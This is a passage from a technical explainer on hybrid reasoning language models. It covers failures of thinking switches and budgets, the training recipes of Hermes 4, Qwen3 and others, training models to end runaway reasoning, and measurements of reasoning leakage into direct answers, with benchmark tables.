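Very small budgets can be worse than no reasoning. Lin and colleagues let models write one trace of up to 2,048 tokens per question, then cut that trace at different points and measured the answer after each cut. With 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma, a version of Google's Gemma that generates text by gradual denoising, scored more than 13 percentage points lower on both images and video than it did with reasoning off. Larger budgets generally helped. A short fragment may commit the model to an approach before it has found the right one, or leave it in an unfamiliar position. Lin and colleagues closed the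 trace with only the usual end marker, without a sentence like Qwen3's, so the result may not apply exactly to Qwen3's method.

### How switches fail

A switch made for one model may not work on the next. Qwen3.6 reasons by default and does not support Qwen3's "/no_think" flag. A developer who moves from Qwen3 to Qwen3.6 and keeps adding the flag to messages will see no error, but may get a long reasoning trace that they have to wait and pay for.

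Two valid controls can also contradict each other. Qwen3's template adds the empty block whenever `enable_thinking` is false, without checking the messages for flags. If the user has typed "/think", the prompt contains a request for reasoning followed by a closed reasoning block. The block is probably the stronger signal because it comes last, but the training conversations Qwen describes only cover conflicts between flags. An application that offers both controls should remove one of them from the text before passing it to the model.

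A similar clash occurs with prefilling, where a developer writes the first words of the model's answer to set its format or direction. The empty think block and the prefilled words both belong at the start of the assistant's turn. According to *server : support jinja extra template kwargs*, an earlier change to llama.cpp, users cannot turn on `enable_thinking` and prefill an answer at the same time.

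Some failures are ordinary programming errors. On the discussion page for Qwen3.8-27B, edwardyoon79 proposed adding a missing "medium" branch to the template, and another user reported an error because "high" was missing. Qwen's official levels do not include "high", but other software may send it, so the community template for vLLM treats "high" as "xhigh".

When a model doesn't support a setting, an error can be better than a silent failure. The sample code for the reasoning-only Qwen3.8 flagship, which Interfaze reproduces, still contains `enable_thinking`. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* reports that an official Qwen3.8 template stops with a fatal error if someone sets it to false. This is probably the flagship's template, since the 27-billion-parameter model has an off setting. The community version removes the error and inserts the empty block anyway. This gives users a faster mode, but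 Qwen does not support it in that model and may never have trained it.

Mistakes in the conversation history are harder to notice. The same project reports that an official template can put an empty think block before an old trace if the application has stored the trace as part of the answer. The prompt then contains an example of the model reasoning after an empty block, which non-reasoning mode is supposed to prevent. *qwen3.6-enhanced.jinja* (allanchan339, 2026) reports that when a think block in Qwen3.6's history had no closing tag, reasoning spilled into later turns and the model did not use its tools. Qwen3.5 had seemed unaffected by the same fault, partly because its template deleted most old traces and the broken blocks with them. This is one developer's experience, but it shows how changing the way a template handles old traces can expose a previously harmless fault.

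*S1Arena-MM* provides the best evidence that apparently equivalent switches can differ. Lin and colleagues compared two ways to stop a model from writing a reasoning trace. One was the official off setting. The other was a budget of zero, which they produced by taking the reasoning-mode prompt and closing the trace before it contained any text. For the Qwen3.5 models, the two prompts were identical. For Qwen3.8-27B, the zero-budget prompt had an extra line setting the reasoning effort, and for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma it had a flag that turned reasoning on. The models whose prompts differed were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video with a budget of zero than with reasoning off.

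The gap probably arises because the prompt asks for reasoning and then presents an empty trace, a combination that may have been rare in the models' training. The experiment does not test this explanation, and it covers only multiple-choice decisions, not written answers. But the gap is large enough to distort a comparison of the two modes. A researcher who used a zero budget as the baseline for these models would underestimate how well they answer directly and credit reasoning with an improvement that came partly from the prompt.

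## Training both behaviours into one set of weights

A switch works only if the model has learned a separate behaviour for each setting. Nous Research trained Hermes 4 on a mix of reasoning and direct examples, using only supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen team first trained its largest Qwen3 models to reason, mainly through reinforcement learning, and then taught them to answer directly.

### Hermes 4: one mixed dataset

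Teknium and colleagues trained Hermes 4 on about 5 million examples containing 19 billion tokens. Of these examples, 3.5 million include a reasoning trace and 1.6 million do not. The examples with traces are on average five times as long, so they make up more of the training than their number suggests. If a direct example has an average length of L tokens, then:

share of tokens from reasoning examples = (3.5 × 5L) / (3.5 × 5L + 1.6 × L) = 17.5 / 19.1 ≈ 92%.

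Reasoning examples make up only 69% of Hermes 4's training examples by number. The same figures imply that direct examples average about 1,000 tokens and reasoning examples about 5,000. The model was trained on roughly 1.6 billion tokens of direct examples and more than 17 billion tokens of reasoning examples.

Nous Research kept a large part of the dataset for Hermes 3, its previous model, and generated most of the rest with other language models. Its main tool for this was DataForge, a program that passes text through a graph of small steps. Each step declares what input it needs and what output it guarantees, and DataForge can connect any two steps that fit. A typical path through the graph looks like this:

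1. DataForge takes a passage of web text. Earlier filters have removed near-duplicates and passages that a language model judged incomplete or badly formatted.
2. A model rewrites the passage as another kind of document. A Wikipedia article might become a rap song.
3. A model writes an instruction based on the new document. The instruction may include the song and ask for a rhetorical analysis of it, or it may use the song only as inspiration for, say, a programming problem.
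4. A generator specialised in that type of instruction writes an answer.
5. A judge model grades the answer, usually on coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. If the answer fails, DataForge revises it until it passes or reaches a maximum number of attempts, after which it discards the example.

The judge never has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer, because language models can recognise and favour their own writing. Nous Research also trained Hermes 4 on the intermediate steps, such as writing instructions and grading answers.

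Web passages do not cover every subject evenly, so the team used two methods to fill the gaps. In the first, a model divided a subject into smaller and smaller topics until each was narrow enough for a few example prompts. In the second, models wrote requests in the voice of invented people, such as a poultry disease specialist who curtly demands repairs to a slow outbreak-tracking dashboard. DeepSeek-R1 could then supply a reasoning trace and an answer. The team used what it calls "a vibe inspection" to choose between the two methods for each subject.

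For tasks with checkable answers, Nous Research used rejection sampling: generating many attempts and keeping only those that pass a check. It had about a thousand verifiers, each a program that checks one type of task. For example, one tests whether structured data fits a required format, and another compares a model's call to an outside tool with the correct call. One collection of reasoning tasks yielded 70,000 accepted solutions. Nous Research often kept several different solutions to the same problem so that the model would see more than one way to reach the answer. These checks mostly test the result, so a trace with a faulty step can still pass if the final answer is right.

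The verifiers run in Atropos, Nous Research's software for reinforcement learning, but for Hermes 4 they only selected examples. The training itself was ordinary next-token prediction, with one restriction on which tokens counted. Written out, the quantity that training reduces is:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log π_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and π_θ is the probability the model gives it after reading everything before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the assistant wrote and 0 for all others, so the model learns to respond to system prompts and user messages without learning to write them. The assistant also writes the reasoning trace, so each token in it counts as much as a token in the answer. Prompts probably take up a larger part of the short direct examples, so with prompts masked, the share of reasoning in the training signal may be somewhat above 92%.

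Training ran for 9,000 steps. Each step used 384 sequences of 16,384 tokens, with several short examples packed into one sequence and kept from influencing each other. The total was about 56.6 billion tokens, or about three passes over the 19 billion in the dataset. Nous Research's model card lists the dataset at about 60 billion tokens, which probably counts the repeats. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, took 71,616 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips, or about fifteen and a half days if all 192 of the project's chips were running. The 14-billion-parameter model needed a sixteenth of the processor time.

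Imitating good traces does not always make reasoning useful. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate models that the software company JetBrains trained from the same base, one for reasoning and one for direct answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning model averaged 20.0 on the 2025 and 2026 AIME, while the direct model averaged 29.9. The reasoning model moved ahead only after reinforcement learning, with 58.4 against 41.7. Hermes 4 gained a great deal from its traces without a reinforcement learning stage. Its 405-billion-parameter version scored 81.9 on the 2024 AIME with reasoning and 11.4 without.

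### Qwen3: reasoning first, direct answers second

The two largest Qwen3 models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through four stages of training after pretraining on general text. The first, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls a cold start, is a short round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, and removed those that an older Qwen model could solve without working step by step. QwQ-32B, Qwen's earlier reasoning model, wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, and those whose reasoning did not match the final answer. It kept this stage as small as it could so that learning by imitation would not limit the model's later improvement by trial and error.

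The next stage was reinforcement learning on only 3,995 reasoning problems, chosen to be as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. The method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The 235-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

At this point the models could reason but had no direct mode. Qwen added one through thinking mode fusion, another round of supervised fine-tuning that mixed reasoning and direct examples. To preserve the model's existing reasoning ability, the team had it answer the cold-start problems again and used its good responses as the reasoning examples. The direct examples were more varied and included programming, mathematics, creative writing, role-play and a large amount of translation. The team checked their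 quality against automatically generated checklists. The report doesn't give the number of examples or the ratio of reasoning to direct examples.

Finally, general reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task in both modes. Some rewards came from fixed rules, such as a check that the response had the required format. For others, an older Qwen model compared the response with a reference answer. Where no reference existed, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the response.

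Qwen tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages, which makes it possible to see roughly what each one cost.

| Test | Reasoning on: after reasoning RL | Reasoning on: after fusion | Reasoning on: after general RL | Reasoning off: after fusion | Reasoning off: after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed general tasks (LiveBench) | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
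| Spotting false premises (CounterFactQA) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| Function calls (BFCL v3) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
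| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

(RL stands for reinforcement learning. CounterFactQA and ToolUse are Qwen's own tests.)

The later stages made the model more versatile and improved its instruction-following in both modes. But with reasoning on, its score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 in competition maths and from 68.4 to 65.7 in programming. Qwen suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

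The 2.4-point loss on the AIME is small, since the test has 30 questions and each is worth 3.3 points. Averaging 64 attempts per question makes the score steadier, but 30 questions are still weak evidence of how the model does on other problems. The results also don't show that the direct mode alone caused the losses. Fusion accounts for most of the loss in maths but less than half in programming, where the larger fall came during general reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the direct examples, Qwen would have needed to put a second model through the same stages with reasoning examples only.

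The table is also relevant to Lin's account of why Qwen later separated the modes. Qwen's separate 235-billion-parameter reasoning model, released in July 2025, scored 10.8 points higher than the hybrid on the 2025 AIME. If merging lowered that hybrid's score about as much as it lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's, undoing the merger would explain only a small part of the gain. The comparison is loose because the models and exams differ, and because a team that does not have to add a direct mode can also spend longer on reasoning.

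### Teaching small models both modes at once

The six smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, were trained by distillation from the two large models instead of going through the four stages. Each small model was first trained on responses that the large models, its teachers, had generated with reasoning on and off. It then generated its own responses in one mode or the other, and training reduced the difference, measured as the KL divergence, between its probabilities for each next token and the teacher's.

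This second phase, known as on-policy distillation, has two advantages. The teacher corrects the small model in situations the small model actually gets into, including after its own mistakes. The teacher also gives detailed feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning may provide a single score for a response thousands of tokens long. Qwen compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics and programming problems.

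| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teachers' text | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the teachers, so only a developer that already has a strong hybrid model gets the saving.

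Qwen also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the small model could solve. Given 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 90.0% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once, both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93.3% after distillation. That is a difference of one question on a 30-question exam. The 2025 results also differ by one question, so these two exams don't provide enough evidence for the claim. The evidence that distillation takes less compute and produces a more accurate model is much stronger.

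### Choosing the direct examples

Hermes 4 and Qwen3 used largely separate material for the two modes, but other developers have tried to connect them. GLM-4.5V, a hybrid from Z.ai that handles images as well as text, was trained on a mixture of reasoning and direct examples. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning examples with the trace removed worked better as direct examples than a separately curated set. One possible reason is that the two modes then give the same answers in the same style, so the model has to learn only whether to write a trace. The report gives no scores for the comparison. The approach also requires reasoning examples that cover everything the direct mode has to do.

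Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-8B provides the best evidence that adding a direct mode need not damage reasoning. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and a reasoning-only model from Qwen's 8-billion-parameter base model. Both used the same reasoning data, and the hybrid also received examples of direct answers. With reasoning on, the hybrid matched the reasoning-only model.

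They credit two choices for this result. For general topics, the training data paired each prompt with two responses, one with reasoning and one without, while the mathematics, science and programming examples all had reasoning traces. Later, during reinforcement learning with a reward model to improve response quality, they split the prompts in every batch equally between the two modes.

This is close to the controlled test of merging that Qwen's releases lack. It covers one small model and addresses only half of Lin's complaint, because it does not show whether the direct mode is as good as a separate instruct model. But the result makes it hard to argue that a model of this size lacks the capacity for both behaviours.

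The order of training may matter too. Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning one subject at a time, starting with general response quality, then instruction-following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. They found that later stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones. Qwen3's general stage came last, after the specialised reasoning training, and the model got slightly worse at mathematics and programming. A developer who wants to protect hard reasoning could try Nvidia's order, but the two recipes differ in too many other ways to be sure that the order caused the different results.

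It is less clear how much of the data each mode should get. Like Hermes 4, BlueLM-2.5-3B leaned towards reasoning, with nine training passes over the long reasoning examples and three over the ordinary ones (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 2025). *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) instead recommends equal shares. Its model chooses between two styles of reasoning about images, and it favoured the style with more training examples. Reinforcement learning reduced this bias but did not remove it. The bias matters most for hybrids that choose the mode automatically. It should matter less when the user sets the mode, though an imbalance could still leave one mode poorly trained.

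### Reasoning that does not stop

A hybrid model also has to learn when to end its reasoning trace. After its main training, the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 reasoned on 60% of LiveCodeBench problems until it filled its maximum context of 40,960 tokens, which left no room for an answer. None of its training examples was longer than about 16,000 tokens, so it had not copied this behaviour from them.

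Teknium and colleagues fixed the problem with a second round of supervised fine-tuning:

1. They gave the model a large set of prompts, mostly in science, mathematics and programming, and kept the responses that were still unfinished after 30,000 tokens.
2. If the model was still inside its reasoning trace, they inserted a closing think tag at that point and let it write an answer from the incomplete reasoning.
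3. They trained the model on only two tokens in each of these examples, the closing tag and the marker that ends the response. In the formula above, mₜ was 0 everywhere else. (They had wanted to train only the closing tag, but their software always included the end marker.)
4. They mixed in ordinary examples from the first round, with the usual mask.

The model therefore learned to stop at about 30,000 tokens without learning to imitate the long, unfinished reasoning before it. Unlike Qwen3's thinking budget, this limit is built into the weights, so a user cannot change it for each request.

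The team tried a limit of 20,000 tokens before choosing 30,000. It also tried training on each whole cut-off response instead of the two tokens, and ran a control that replaced the cut-off responses with ordinary examples.

| | After main training | Tag only, 30,000 | Tag only, 20,000 | Whole response, 20,000 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, score | 55.0 | 55.4 | 35.4 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
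| GPQA, score | 57.4 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, score | 28.6 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 46.0 |
| AIME 2024, unfinished traces | 28.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 34.0% | 15.1% |
| GPQA, unfinished traces | 18.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 49.6% | 30.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, unfinished traces | 60.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39.7% | 24.2% |

(A trace counted as unfinished at 40,960 tokens of context in the 30,000-token test and at 32,768 tokens of output in the 20,000-token experiments.)

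Training only the tag almost eliminated unfinished traces. With the lower limit of 20,000 tokens, the score on the 2024 AIME fell by nearly 20 points, presumably because many of the problems needed more reasoning than the limit allowed. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, that score did not fall, and the largest loss on any of the four tests was about two points, on the 2025 AIME.

Training on the whole response often made the problem worse. On GPQA, the share of unfinished traces rose from 18.2% to 49.6%, even though every cut-off example ended with a closing tag. Teknium and colleagues suspect that certain phrases, such as a repeated "Alternatively", make the model reason for longer. A dataset selected for very long traces would contain many such phrases, and thousands of tokens of them would outweigh one closing tag. The team also saw loops and nonsense in these traces but did not measure how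 common they were.

The LiveCodeBench score rose from 28.6 to 42.5 after the length training, but much of that gain probably came from the second round of ordinary training. The control, which had no examples of forced stopping, reached 46.0. The team thinks the second round may have corrected a fault in the first, and it also included some longer reasoning examples. The closing tag does explain why the traces ended, since the control still left 24.2% of them unfinished.

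Nous Research saw no need for this treatment in its larger models, and size seems to matter for Qwen as well. Kojic and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often failed to close the think tag and would reason indefinitely. Without a cap, the two models' benchmark scores were close to zero, so the researchers limited every reasoning model they tested to 32,000 thinking tokens. They suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own responses, because the larger ones stop much more reliably. Qwen3-4B did learn mainly by distillation, which is consistent with that explanation. But the second phase of distillation used the model's own responses, so the cause cannot simply be that it was never trained on them.

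The way Kojic and colleagues ran the models may have contributed. They always selected the most likely next token, which can trap a model in repetition, whereas Qwen recommends some randomness and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. But this is probably not the whole cause, because Qwen warns in its model card for Qwen3.5-2B that the model is more prone than others in the family to "thinking loops" that may prevent it from finishing, even with the recommended settings. Qwen does not say how often this happens. It advises developers to adjust the settings for their own use and to watch the output as it arrives so they can interrupt a loop. A stronger penalty on repeated tokens can help, but it sometimes makes the model mix languages.

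A model can run out of tokens while reasoning without being stuck in a loop. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on, under the same output limit it used for direct answers. Reasoning often lowered the scores on three of six datasets, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before answering. Some of those traces might have ended normally with a higher limit. A developer who sees missing answers should raise the limit and check whether the traces finish before retraining the model.

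### What each mode could do after training

Qwen3's scores show fairly clearly how much a reasoning trace adds at different model sizes. Each cell gives the score with reasoning on, then the score with reasoning off.

| Qwen3 model | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235B | 92.7 / 89.2 | 85.7 / 40.1 | 70.7 / 35.3 |
| 32B | 90.9 / 85.7 | 81.4 / 31.0 | 65.7 / 31.3 |
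| 14B | 88.6 / 82.0 | 79.3 / 31.7 | 63.5 / 29.0 |
| 8B | 87.5 / 79.5 | 76.0 / 29.1 | 57.5 / 22.8 |
| 4B | 83.7 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 25.0 | 54.2 / 21.3 |
| 1.7B | 73.9 / 64.4 | 48.3 / 13.4 | 33.2 / 11.6 |
| 0.6B | 55.6 / 44.6 | 10.7 / 3.4 | 12.3 / 3.6 |

Reasoning roughly doubles the mathematics and programming scores, or better, at every model size. It adds much less on the knowledge test, 3.5 points for the largest model and 11 for the smallest. Part of the programming gap comes from the instructions, because Qwen told the models to return only the program in direct mode but dropped this restriction with reasoning on.

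On one test of reading text in images, reasoning slightly lowered the score of Qwen3.5-2B, from 85.4 to 84.5.

The gap between the modes is wider in Hermes 4, and it extends to knowledge. The table below uses results from Teknium and colleagues to compare the largest Hermes 4 with Cogito 405B, a hybrid with the same number of parameters, and to compare the two hybrids built on Qwen's 14-billion-parameter base model.

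| Test | Hermes 4 405B | Cogito 405B | Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.2 / 73.6 | 91.4 / 90.4 | 84.1 / 79.2 | 84.7 / 81.5 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 80.6 / 58.3 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 74.3 / 61.9 | 77.5 / 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 70.6 / 39.4 | 68.2 / 56.2 | 60.2 / 39.0 | 62.0 / 53.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 25.8 / 22.1 | 30.4 / 30.2 | 5.5 / 4.3 | 5.6 / 4.7 |
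| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 81.9 / 11.4 | 40.8 / 17.7 | 55.4 / 11.0 | 77.5 / 28.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 61.4 / 28.1 | 40.9 / 32.2 | 42.5 / 35.0 | 61.2 / 29.2 |

With reasoning off, Hermes 4 405B scored 73.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, while Cogito scored 90.4. Hermes 4 reached 87.2 with reasoning on, so most of the relevant knowledge must still be in its weights, but the direct mode fails to use it.

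Cogito's result shows that a hybrid of this size can answer such questions directly almost as well as with a trace. Cogito may have kept its direct mode strong by giving up some reasoning ability, since it scored only half as much as Hermes 4 on the AIME with reasoning on. But the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did well in both modes, scoring 78.2 on the AIME with reasoning and 86.5 on MMLU without it in the same set of tests. Good reasoning therefore does not require a direct mode as weak as Hermes 4's.

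The 92% share of reasoning tokens may well be part of the cause, but the comparison with Cogito cannot establish this. Teknium and colleagues do not describe Cogito's training, and although its size suggests that it began from Llama 3.1 like Hermes 4, they do not confirm this. They also report no MMLU score for Llama itself, so their results cannot show how much of the weakness came from the Hermes training and how much was already present in Llama.

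The other Hermes 4 models are evidence that the share of reasoning data alone does not explain the gap between the modes. All three sizes trained for the same number of tokens on the same mixture, but the gap on MMLU was 13.6 points at 405 billion parameters, 11.7 at 70 billion and only 4.9 at 14 billion. The 14-billion model is the only one built on Qwen3 instead of Llama. Qwen's general training included about 5 trillion tokens with extra science, programming and reasoning material, which may have made the base model better at multiple-choice questions before Nous Research began training it. The share of reasoning data could still matter, but its effect must depend on the starting model, the training settings or both.

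The 14-billion-parameter pair is a better comparison than the pair with Cogito, because both models have the same known base. Turning reasoning off lowered Hermes 4's score on GPQA much more than Qwen3's (21.2 points against 8.5), but only slightly more on MMLU. In programming, Hermes 4's direct mode scored higher than Qwen3's, at 35.0 against 29.2, so the Hermes recipe did not weaken direct answers on every task. However, the two recipes differ in nearly everything after the base model, including data sources and the use of distillation.

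Some of the gap could also come from how the models wrote their answers. A model that writes out a few steps in its direct answer has an advantage over one that gives only a letter, and the published scores do not show which models did this. Automatic grading can also misread answers. In an internal check of one popular evaluation program, Teknium and colleagues found that its grading of GPQA answers differed from GPT-4o's 7.3% of the time. Nous Research has published the model outputs from its own tests, so an outside researcher could count how many of Hermes 4's answers were wrong and how many were right but in the wrong format. Testing whether the data mixture is to blame would be more expensive, because it would require training the same Llama model several times with different shares of direct examples. Teknium and colleagues report no such experiment.

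## Checking that reasoning really turns off

Reasoning leakage is reasoning behaviour that appears in the answer when the user has turned reasoning off. In an example from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B attempted a geometry problem from the 2024 AIME with reasoning off. After the empty think block, it wrote a step-by-step solution, added "Wait — this is not correct" partway through, and ended with the wrong answer, 51. With reasoning on, it found the right answer, 113.

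Leakage makes users pay and wait for text they tried to switch off. It also matters to anyone comparing the safety of the two modes, since the "off" results may include some reasoning.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the average length of an answer in tokens. It directly reflects the cost of generating the answer, but it doesn't distinguish a clear worked solution from a page of second thoughts. Researchers therefore also count words that tend to signal reconsideration, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Wang and colleagues used both measures on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, to compare Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Qwen model that has no reasoning mode.

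| Test | Measure | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Correct | 92.8% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| | Average tokens | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| | Reconsideration words, all answers | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Correct | 63.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| | Average tokens | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| | Reconsideration words, all answers | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
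| GPQA | Correct | 59.1% | 47.9% | 30.2% |
| | Average tokens | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |
| | Reconsideration words, all answers | 66,152 | 616 | 0 |

On the AIME, turning reasoning off cut output length by almost two thirds and removed over 98% of the reconsideration words. The 184 reconsideration words that remained come to fewer than one per answer, assuming about 300 answers, as the group's later per-answer figures imply. But the direct answers were still more than twice as long as the older model's.

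The third measure uses another language model as a judge. Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sort responses from three sizes of Qwen3 into three groups: no reasoning, explicit reasoning inside the think block, and implicit reasoning in the answer after an empty block. It put 92% to 100% of the responses generated with reasoning turned off in the implicit group. The same group's later paper, *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested the judge on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the judge detected no reasoning in them.

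The judge's verdicts are hard to interpret. The example prompt in the 2025 paper includes the instruction "reason step by step", and a 703-token answer to a maths problem almost certainly contains some working. If the judge found no reasoning in such answers, it may have relied partly on the empty think block, which only the hybrid's responses contain. The judge and the word count also give different estimates of how common leakage is. In one AIME run, Qwen3-8B's responses contained only 24 reconsideration words in total, yet the judge found implicit reasoning in 98% of them. The judge seems to flag nearly any visible working, while the word count catches only open second-guessing. A developer should report both measures, along with response length.

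### A fairer baseline

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a weak baseline because it differs from Qwen3-8B in much more than the lack of a reasoning mode. It comes from an earlier generation, was trained on different data, and solved only 6.7% of the AIME problems. A model that is better at math may write longer solutions simply because it gets further into each problem.

How long Qwen3-8B's direct answers seem depends on the model they are compared with. They look short next to those of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model without a reasoning mode, which averaged 9,932 tokens per AIME answer in Wang and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct used about two reconsideration words per answer and solved 63.3% of the problems. The result also supports the suspicion that Qwen's separate instruct models, of which this is one, owed part of their large gains in maths to working written out in the answer.

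To isolate the effect of combining the modes, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 maths examples each. One was trained only on examples with reasoning traces, one only on direct answers, and the hybrid on a mix of the two in a ratio of about five to four. The table shows their results on MATH500.

| Model | Reasoning on: correct | Reasoning on: tokens | Reasoning off: correct | Reasoning off: tokens |
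|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-only | 86.7% | 4,341 | – | – |
| Direct-only | – | – | 53.1% | 430 |
| Hybrid | 86.1% | 4,539 | 77.4% | 2,971 |

With reasoning on, the hybrid was about as good as the reasoning-only model, which agrees with Nvidia's finding for Nemotron-Cascade. With reasoning off, it wrote seven times as much as the direct-only model, and its accuracy was 24 percentage points higher. It also used 64,622 reconsideration words, about 60% as many as in its reasoning mode. The direct-only model used none, so the hybrid very probably learned to use them from its reasoning examples.

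All three models were trained on the same total number of examples, so the hybrid's training included fewer than half as many direct answers as the direct-only model's. Some of the leakage may therefore come from too few direct-answer examples, which would be easier to fix than a conflict between the two modes.

The AIME results from this experiment are less reliable. In one table, the hybrid's direct mode gets 5% correct with 854 tokens, while in another, what appears to be the same model gets 23.3% with 5,744 tokens. The first pair of figures is identical to the pair for a different model in the paper, so it is probably a copying error. If so, the hybrid leaked heavily on the AIME as well.

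### Four changes to the training data

Wang and colleagues then looked for training choices that reduce leakage. The table shows how each choice affected direct answers to MATH500 in models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Change | Number of examples | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 20,000 → 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for each mode | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
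| Two direct answers per reasoning example, up from about one | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Two phases instead of one mixture | 80,000 | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

Each increase in training data shortened the direct answers without lowering their accuracy on MATH500. The benefit did not carry over well to GPQA, where answers from the model trained on 140,000 examples still averaged 4,583 tokens, compared with 977 before training. All the examples were mathematical, so the model may have learned to be brief mainly on maths.

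In the second experiment, the paired dataset included each question twice, once with a reasoning trace and once with a direct answer. The unpaired dataset used different questions for the two modes. Training on the unpaired dataset shortened Qwen's direct answers, but at 80,000 examples it also lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 56.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the length by less than 5%. These results are too little evidence to rule out pairing, which Nvidia used for part of its training data with good results.

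A larger share of direct answers also lowered accuracy in the reasoning mode. When the mixture went from two reasoning examples per direct answer to one reasoning example per four direct answers, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.1% on MATH500 and from 31.3% to 20.6% on the harder 2024 AIME. Wang and colleagues describe the reasoning mode as largely unaffected, which is fair for MATH500 but not for AIME. A moderate increase in direct answers looks safer than a large one.

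The two-phase method teaches reasoning first and then trains on a mixture of reasoning and direct answers, the same order as Qwen3. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces dominate a mixed dataset and make it harder for the model to learn to answer briefly, whereas a model that can already reason only has to learn when to do so. They did not test this explanation. With 20,000 to 80,000 examples, two-phase training shortened the answers, but they were 11 to 19 points less accurate than those of a model trained on the mixture alone. This gap almost disappeared at 140,000 examples.

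The final recipe combines two phases with 140,000 examples. It keeps paired questions, because using each question only once would have made the dataset smaller, and it keeps the two modes at nearly equal shares. Compared with a single mixture of 80,000 examples, the recipe cut direct answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reconsideration words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%. The extra data accounts for roughly three fifths of the reduction in length, and the two phases account for the rest. (The 1,086-token model is not the 2,971-token hybrid from the controlled comparison. Both had 80,000 examples, but the paper is inconsistent about which version of Qwen2.5-7B the latter started from.)

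The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 75.4% right on the same test with 641 tokens, so the recipe made direct answers about as short as the original's but less accurate. On the science and maths subjects of MMLU, the recipe halved the length of direct answers compared with the single mixture, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the original model's 66.3%. Much of the single mixture's advantage there seems to have come from leaked reasoning.

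But longer direct answers do not always help. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the recipe's direct answers averaged 736 tokens and were right 56.5% of the time, while the original model's answers averaged 17 tokens and were right 69.0% of the time.

### Giving each mode its own weights

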